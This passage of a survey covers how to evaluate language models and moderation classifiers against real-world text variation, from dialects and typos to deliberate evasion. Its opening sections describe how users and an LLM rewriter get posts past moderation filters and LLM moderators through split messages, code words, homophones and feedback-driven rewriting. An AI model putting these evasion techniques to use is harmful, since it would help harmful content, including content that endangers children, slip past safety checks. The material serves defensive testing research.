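Research on commercial moderation services is still limited (*Lost in Moderation*, 2025). The clearest recent evidence of how people respond to such a service comes from Roblox, a game platform that many children use. For *An Evaluation of Chat Safety Moderations in Roblox*, Kaushik and colleagues (2026) recorded about 2 million public chat messages from four games in 2024 and 2025. The platform's filter had replaced part of the text with hash marks in about 4% of the messages, and a small group of users had written most of these filtered messages.

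The researchers then read 12,612 messages from 94 users whom the filter had caught repeatedly. Many kept trying to get past it by respelling words, using abbreviations and code words, rephrasing the sentence, or testing several versions to see what would pass. Most often, they spread the meaning over several messages that each seemed harmless alone, since the filter checked messages one at a time.

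As in an adversarial attack, people try a version, see the result and try again, and they can see from the hash marks which part of the message failed. But their edits differ from those in an attack. Kaushik and colleagues do not list thesaurus synonyms among the techniques people use, and a program that alters one text at a time cannot produce a message split across five. The study cannot measure how common evasion is or how often it succeeds, because it sampled users who had already been caught. Roblox (2026) has since added larger models to judge uncertain cases and reports that its filter is now better at detecting disguised spellings.

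Some people evade classifiers by using ordinary, correctly spelled words as code. PolitiFact describes anti-vaccination Facebook groups that called themselves "Dance Party", and Instagram users who called vaccinated people "swimmers". *Algospeak, Hiding in the Open* (2026) treats such language as a trade-off between being understood by a wide audience and avoiding detection. A new code word is hard for a filter to detect but also hard for outsiders to understand. As more people learn it, it becomes something like slang.

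People who want to fool a classifier may not need to disguise their writing. *Silencing Empowerment, Allowing Bigotry* audited the automatic moderator on the streaming site Twitch by sending more than 107,000 existing comments through it. On some datasets, up to 94% of the hateful messages got through unaltered. When the researchers added slurs to these messages, the moderator removed all of them. It also blocked up to 89.5% of harmless messages that used sensitive words to teach or encourage. A worst-case attack on such a filter would mostly measure a weakness that anyone can find by leaving out slurs.

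Writers on Chinese platforms can disguise a word by replacing a character with another that sounds the same. For *Lost in Pronunciation*, Guo, He and colleagues (2025) collected 500 offensive posts disguised this way from the social network RedNote. They object that most earlier tests used rules that don't capture users' creativity. Prompting models with Pinyin, the standard spelling of Chinese sounds in Roman letters, recovered much of the accuracy lost to these disguises.

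For *EvoHarmBench*, Jian, Cui and colleagues (2026) started with 5,002 posts that got past the filters of Chinese platforms and were later reported by users. They asked seven large language models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, to act as moderators. On average, the models missed 38.4% of the posts as people had written them. Another language model then rewrote the posts over 12 rounds, using the moderators' responses to improve its strategy. By the end, 80.3% of the rewritten posts got past the moderators and, as judged by a model, kept their harmful meaning.

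The 38.4% miss rate applies only to posts that had already got past a filter. The 80.3% depends on a rewriter with unusual advantages. It received each moderator's decision and also its reasons, which real users would not normally see. It was also a capable model that rarely refused the task. When Jian and colleagues used a smaller model, Qwen3-32B, to rewrite posts to get past Gemini 3.1 Pro, the success rate was 39.9%, compared with 73.0% for the main rewriter. Gemini had missed 37.1% of the posts before any rewriting, so the smaller model's rewrites added almost nothing.

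Training on ordinary moderation data gave the models little protection against the rewriter. Jian and colleagues trained three small models on 5,000 labelled posts from a real platform. The rewriter's success rate fell from 92.2% to 89.1% against one model and rose slightly against the other two.

### When is a worst-case test the right one?

A worst-case test suits a system whose users search for its failures, because they will keep trying after an average phrasing fails. How long they search also matters. For example, the two invented models from the comparison of worst-case and expected error could each filter the same 100 harmful messages, with 1,000 possible versions of each message. Model A would miss only one version of each of 80 messages, while Model B would miss half the versions of each of 10 messages.

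| Different versions tried per message | Messages that get past A | Messages that get past B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.08 | 5 |
| 20 | 1.6 | 10 |
| 125 | 10 | 10 |
| 1,000 | 80 | 10 |

The figures are averages for someone who picks versions at random. With one try, they match the expected error, and with 1,000 they match the worst-case error. Model A is the better filter against people who give up before 125 tries, and Model B is better against more persistent people. Testing with an attack that makes thousands of queries would therefore favor Model B, even for a site where people give up after 20 tries and Model A would work better.

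It is hard to decide how many tries to assume an evader makes. Feedback helps people find a working version sooner than they would by choosing at random, but a platform that suspends accounts after repeated violations cuts the search short. Evaders also learn from each other's successes, so the attempts of thousands of people may amount to a single long search. Rewrites that beat one filter often beat another. When Jian and colleagues took rewrites developed against one of three models and tried them on the other two, about half still got through with their meaning intact.

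A security test should give the attack the same feedback and number of tries that a real evader has. Its edits should include the ones evaders make, such as splitting a message or using a code word. An attack should count as successful only if readers still understand the harmful message. If one missed message could do serious harm, as when an adult is trying to arrange a meeting with a child, it makes sense to assume a persistent opponent and allow many tries.

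Such a test also needs harmless messages. Without them, a filter can bring its worst-case error down to zero by blocking everything. EvoHarmBench, for example, contains only harmful posts, so it would give that filter a perfect score. As Twitch's moderator shows, such a filter would harm people who use a sensitive word for a good reason and aren't trying to fool anyone.

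## How can a test measure the variation that users produce?

Most users of a language model are not trying to fool it, so a test of how well it serves them needs wording like theirs. The test also needs the right answer to each item and an estimate of how often users produce each kind of wording. Researchers build such tests in five main ways, and each has a weakness.

| Method | Realism | Coverage | Right answers | Cost |
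|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sampling users' text | High | Good for common wording, poor for small groups | Someone must work them out | High, mostly for labelling |
| Speakers rewriting items | Fairly high | A few dialects at a time | Usually carry over, after checks | High |
| Dialect rules | Mixed | Many dialects, mainly their grammar | Usually carry over | Low once the rules exist |
| Templates | Low | Whatever the tester thinks of | Known in advance | Low |
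| Small edits by experts | Fairly high | Chosen differences in meaning | The expert sets them | A few minutes per item |

### Collecting what people write

A random sample of users' messages contains slang, dialect and typing errors about as often as users produce them. A small sample misses most of that range. *Micro Language Models Enable Instant Responses*, a 2026 paper, describes a set of 200 chatbot prompts collected from eight people. Of these prompts, 93.5% asked for advice, facts or explanations.

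Even a large sample contains little text from small groups. If 2% of messages are in a certain dialect, a sample of 1,000 will include about 20 of them. A model that answers 16 of those 20 correctly scores 80%, with a margin of error of about 18 percentage points. Cutting the margin to 5 points takes about 250 messages in that dialect, which means sampling about 12,500 messages overall unless the tester seeks out more of its speakers.

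Real messages also lack correct labels to check a model's judgements against. In *When Noise Fabricates Bias*, Ryu, Lee and colleagues (2026) studied whether messy text changes how language models judge social bias. They used model-written text because people disagree about whether a real post leans towards a stereotype, and a labelling error would be indistinguishable from an error by the model judging the text.

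Some tests need no labels because they check only whether a model's answer stays the same. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues (2020) changed details in unlabelled tweets addressed to airlines, choosing details that should not affect the sentiment. For example, they replaced "Cuba" with "Canada" in a tweet asking an airline to be the first to fly to Cuba. Switching locations changed the answer of Google's commercial sentiment model on 20.8% of the tweets. But a model that gives the same wrong answer both times passes this kind of test.

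### Rewriting by speakers and by rule

A test can have speakers of a dialect rewrite items from an existing benchmark, since the original answers usually still apply. Lin and colleagues had AAVE speakers do this, and gave the programming problems to speakers with a computer science background. The models' average accuracy fell from 59.7% on the Standard English problems to 52.9% on the rewrites. But only one person rewrote each problem, so the results partly reflect individual writers' habits.

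A cheaper method is to generate the variation with rules. In *VALUE*, Ziems, Chen and colleagues (2022) turned linguists' descriptions of African American Vernacular English (AAVE) into a program that covers 11 features of the dialect. The program analyses a sentence's grammar and makes a change only where the dialect allows it. For example, it turns "He doesn't have a camera" into "He don't have no camera". It adds the "no" only because "a camera" is indefinite. The program also swaps words using a list of 1,988 pairs drawn from tweets.

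A RoBERTa model that classifies film reviews scored 94.6% on the Standard English versions and 92.4% on the versions generated by rules. It scored 92.0% on a smaller set that AAVE speakers had approved or rewritten.

*Multi-VALUE* (Ziems, Held and colleagues, 2022) extended the method to 189 features and 50 English dialects. The rules come from eWAVE, an atlas of English grammar compiled by linguists. One rule turns "The boy was scolded by the teacher" into "The boy give the teacher scold", a passive found in Singaporean English.

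Speakers mostly approved of the individual rules. Of the 92 rules with enough examples to report, 74 were more than 95% accurate. Another 97 rules have no reported accuracy. Small error rates add up, as they do with word swaps. At 95% accuracy per change, a sentence with eight independent changes has a 66% chance of being entirely correct. Speakers of Indian English accepted 66.1% of the altered questions they checked, and speakers of Chicano English accepted 82.7%.

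Some errors in rule-made dialect text come from applying a rule where it doesn't belong. AAVE allows "Rolanda bed" for "Rolanda's bed", but a program that removes every possessive ending also turns the brand name "Reese's Pieces" into "Reese Pieces". Oh and colleagues found rule-made text that used "y'all" for dialects whose speakers say "youse". When their annotators rated how common each feature is, the ratings matched eWAVE's only 34% of the time.

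On questions about a passage, BERT's F1 was 77.2 in Standard English and 70.8 in rule-made Indian English. It rose to 72.3 after speakers corrected the rule-made questions, so Ziems and colleagues treat rule-made scores as a lower bound on performance. Lin and colleagues found the opposite for AAVE, where human rewrites caused larger losses than rules did.

The Indian English speakers corrected a program's output, so most of the standard vocabulary and phrasing stayed in place, while the AAVE speakers rewrote whole problems and could change any phrase. A model may therefore handle a dialect worse than its score on rule-generated text suggests.

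A language model can also rewrite the test items. *EnDive* (2025) gives GPT-4o three example sentences for each dialect and has it convert the items into that dialect. This can cover vocabulary that grammar rules leave out, but Lin and colleagues warn that the rewriting model may have the same biases the test is meant to find.

### Testing one ability at a time

A low score on dialect text does not show which part of the language caused the trouble. Ribeiro and colleagues' method, CheckList, tests abilities such as negation, vocabulary and coping with typos separately. It uses three kinds of test:

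- simple sentences with known answers
- changes that should leave the answer alone, such as Cuba to Canada
- changes that should move the answer in a known direction, such as adding "You are lame" to a tweet, which should not make it more positive

Templates supply many of the simple test sentences. A program can fill in "I {negation} {positive verb} the {thing}" to produce "I didn't love the food" and "I can't say I like the service". Five negations, ten verbs and twenty things give 1,000 sentences. Google's sentiment model failed 76.4% of negation tests of this kind.

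That figure shows a serious weakness, but it doesn't estimate how often users would run into it, because the 1,000 sentences are one sentence with different words swapped in. Some failures also come from the test's labels. BERT failed 94.6% of the tests that used neutral sentences such as "The company is Australian", but its training data contained only positive and negative reviews.

CheckList is more useful for finding faults to fix. In a user study, people with it wrote about twice as many tests and found almost three times as many bugs as people without it.

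A classifier that labels every review positive would pass any test that only checks whether its answer stays the same after an edit. Contrast sets can catch this failure because they use small edits that change the right answer. In *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets*, Gardner, Basmova and colleagues (2020) had experts edit a dataset's test items by hand. The experts were often the people who had built the dataset, and they did not choose edits for their effect on a model.

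In one item, the task is to put two events in order, given that Colonel Collins "followed a normal progression once she was picked as a NASA astronaut". Changing "once" to "before" reverses the answer. Most edits took one to three minutes, so 1,000 edits took between 17 and 50 hours. Edits for a grammar-analysis task took about 15 minutes each.

On DROP, a dataset whose questions often need arithmetic, a leading model's F1 fell from 79.9 on the original items to 54.2 on the edited ones. The model answered every version of an item correctly in only 39.0% of the sets.

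Harder items can explain part of such a drop, so Gardner and colleagues also tested people on four of the ten datasets. Human accuracy on film reviews hardly changed. On Quoref, a set of questions about who or what a passage refers to, the human score fell by 6.8 points and the model's by 15.1.

Contrast sets test whether a model responds correctly to small edits that change a sentence's meaning. Because the meaning changes, they do not measure linguistic variation, but a good score on them makes a good score on rewordings more convincing.

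### How much change is realistic?

When testers generate variation, the amount they put in each text can determine the result, as the amount of misspelling did in Karpukhin and colleagues' German translation test.

Ryu and colleagues applied five kinds of noise, including typos, informal spelling and missing punctuation. They set the chance that their program would try to change each word or punctuation mark at values from 0.1 to 1.0. At 1.0, "Unfortunately, we don't have any information" became "Unfortunatepy, we don'r tave an informatiom". The researchers treat 1.0 as an upper bound and about 0.3 as closest to what users write, partly because roughly a quarter of the words in real text messages have nonstandard spellings.

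The same setting can alter different amounts of text, depending on the type of noise. At a setting of 0.3, punctuation noise altered 16% of the tokens, typos and informal spelling altered 25% to 29%, and a mixture of the three altered 47%. Llama 3.1 8B changed its judgement on 4.3% of the texts with punctuation noise and 12.3% of those with the mixture.

Even 0.3 is probably too high for typing errors alone, because many of the nonstandard words in text messages are deliberate, such as "u" for "you". Ryu and colleagues also cite a count in which about a quarter of the tokens on Twitter were missing from a dictionary, but so were 17% of those in edited English, which suggests that many unfamiliar words are not mistakes.

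It is better to count each kind of change in a sample of the intended users' text and have the program make changes at the same rates. The program should also match how errors are spread across messages, because most messages may have none while a few have many. The errors should also look human. *Evaluating Robustness of Large Language Models Against Multilingual Typographical Errors* (2025) describes a generator of human-like typos. A language model rated these typos more natural than crude random ones in nearly all of 12 languages. The model rated both kinds less natural as the error rate rose.

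Dialect rules need the same care. Multi-VALUE applies a feature in every possible place if eWAVE rates it as pervasive, in 60% of places if it is neither pervasive nor rare, and in 30% if it is rare. Pan and colleagues, who used the program for their exam questions, acknowledge that these rates may not match those of real speakers. If people use a feature in 20% of the places where the grammar allows it, applying it in 60% triples its frequency. Ziems and colleagues deliberately used as many features as possible in VALUE and warn that the result may seem exaggerated.

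### Weighting by how often people write that way

A test with equal numbers of items for each kind of wording treats a rare kind as if it were common. To estimate the accuracy that users experience, a tester can weight each kind by its share of real messages:

expected accuracy = Σ w(i) × a(i),

where w(i) is the share of messages of kind i and a(i) is the model's accuracy on them. This is the complement of expected error, with messages grouped by kind.

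Suppose two models have the following accuracies, and two services have different users. All the numbers are invented.

| | Standard English | Informal, with typos | Another dialect | Mixed languages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A's accuracy | 92% | 90% | 80% | 60% |
| Model B's accuracy | 88% | 88% | 86% | 84% |
| Share of messages, first service | 70% | 20% | 8% | 2% |
| Share of messages, second service | 20% | 20% | 50% | 10% |

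| Weighting | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Equal | 80.5% | 86.5% |
| First service | 90.0% | 87.8% |
| Second service | 82.4% | 86.6% |

With equal weights, Model B looks six points better. But Model A would make fewer errors overall on the first service, and Model B would make fewer on the second.

Weights based on past messages can be misleading. Lin and colleagues note that speakers of other dialects may switch to Standard English to get better service, so a dialect can appear less often in a company's records than it would if the model understood it.

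A weighted average can also hide poor performance on one group. On the first service, Model A scores 90.0% overall but fails 40% of the mixed-language messages. Real results show the same problem. In Multi-VALUE, BERT's F1 averaged 71.9 across Standard English and five dialects but was 61.5 on Singaporean English. In Oh and colleagues' dialect recognition test, Claude Opus 4.1 scored about 70% overall but identified only 33% of the Canadian dialogues. A report should therefore give each group's score and margin of error next to the average.

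### Scoring by type and degree of change

The researchers who separated the four purposes of text attacks later proposed a way to use attack programs for evaluation. Chen, Gao and colleagues (2023), in *From Adversarial Arms Race to Model-centric Evaluation*, object that attack research ranks algorithms by how often they fool a model, which gives a developer little idea of what the model can't handle. They would instead give each model a profile of scores for eight types of change:

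- typos, look-alike characters and spellings that sound the same
- synonyms, other words that fit the context, and changed word endings
- rearranged sentences and irrelevant additions

The framework labels each type of change as produced by ordinary users, by attackers, or by both. It also varies the degree of change. It measures this by the share of characters or words altered or, for whole sentences, by the distance between embeddings. For each text and degree, a program makes at least 100 versions, either by rule alone or by using the model's confidence to choose which words to change. The framework reports the average accuracy over these versions and the share of texts on which the model gets every version right.

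Chen and colleagues tried this on two sizes of RoBERTa. On film reviews, the smaller model's average score held up under light typos, but its worst-case score was much lower. The larger model did better on all eight types of change. When the text was changed heavily, most attacks pushed the worst-case score close to zero, so there was little difference left between the models.

To combine the degrees into one score per type, the framework starts with the score at the highest degree and works down:

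V(1) = θ(1), and then V(t) = β × V(t − 1) + (1 − β) × θ(t),

where θ(t) is the model's score at step t. Suppose a model scores 20% on heavily altered texts, 60% on moderately altered ones and 90% on lightly altered ones. With β at 0.5, the value used in the paper, the running score goes from 20% to 40% to 65%. With β at 0.2, it ends at 82.4%. A smaller β therefore gives lightly altered texts more weight, although the paper describes it as doing the reverse.

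Light changes get more weight because they are more likely to be valid. Three annotators checked 50 successful examples for each type and degree. The table gives the share they accepted for four types.

| Type of change | Degree 0.1 | Degree 0.3 | Degree 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typos, measured by characters | 94% | 26% | 2% |
| Synonyms | 32% | 20% | 14% |
| Word endings | 100% | 100% | 98% |
| Rearranged sentences | 28% | 6% | 0% |

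Validity falls as the degree of change increases, but the type of change matters more. Synonym swaps were mostly invalid even when they affected one word in ten, so giving light changes more weight doesn't fix that score. Chen and colleagues suggest that later versions could use human validity ratings as weights.

Valid text can still be unrealistic. Annotators accepted nearly all the texts in which 80% of the words had new endings, but few people write that way. The framework's average also counts every generated version equally, so it estimates users' experience only if testers weight each version by how often users write it.

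### When the wording changes the answer

A rewrite can make the original answer wrong even if every speaker accepts the new sentence. Oh and colleagues found this problem in an earlier system's instructions for a rule about verb tenses. The worked example in those instructions accidentally left out the word "yesterday", and the language model that followed it learned to drop expressions of time. The model could turn "It rained on Monday" into "It has rained", which no longer answers a question about the day.

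In some tasks, the right answer depends on which dialect's rules the test applies. In CoLA, one of the tasks in VALUE, a model judges whether a sentence is grammatical. "She study linguistics" is ungrammatical in Standard English but grammatical in AAVE. Ziems and colleagues made no speaker-checked version of CoLA because it was unclear how to translate sentences that are ungrammatical on purpose. They did score models on a version generated by rules, but a change in that score is hard to interpret.

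Having people answer the rewritten items would catch many of these problems. They should speak the dialect, because other readers may misunderstand a double negative too, as Pan and colleagues point out.

### Items that the model has already seen

Many rewritten tests, including Lin and colleagues', start from public benchmarks, which may be in a model's training data. If a model has memorised the standard version of a problem but doesn't recognise the rewrite, the test will show a gap caused by memorisation rather than by difficulty with the dialect.

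Suppose a model can solve 70% of 100 problems, whether they are in Standard English or rewritten, but has memorised the answers to 20 of the Standard English versions. In Standard English, it gets those 20 right and solves 70% of the other 80, scoring 76. If it doesn't recall the memorised answers when it sees the rewrites, it scores 70 on them, and the test shows a gap of six points. If it does recall them, both scores are too high.

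Memorisation has distorted benchmark scores before. In *Measure and Improve Robustness in NLP Models*, Wang, Wang and Yang (2021) describe a study that found substantial overlap between the test and training questions in several question-answering benchmarks. Many models did much worse on the questions they could not have memorised.

New, unpublished items avoid the problem for a while. If a tester has to reuse public ones, speakers of Standard English can reword them too. Comparing a model's scores on those rewordings with its scores on the dialect versions separates the effect of dialect from that of unfamiliar wording. Comparing the dialect scores with the original benchmark score would mix the two effects.
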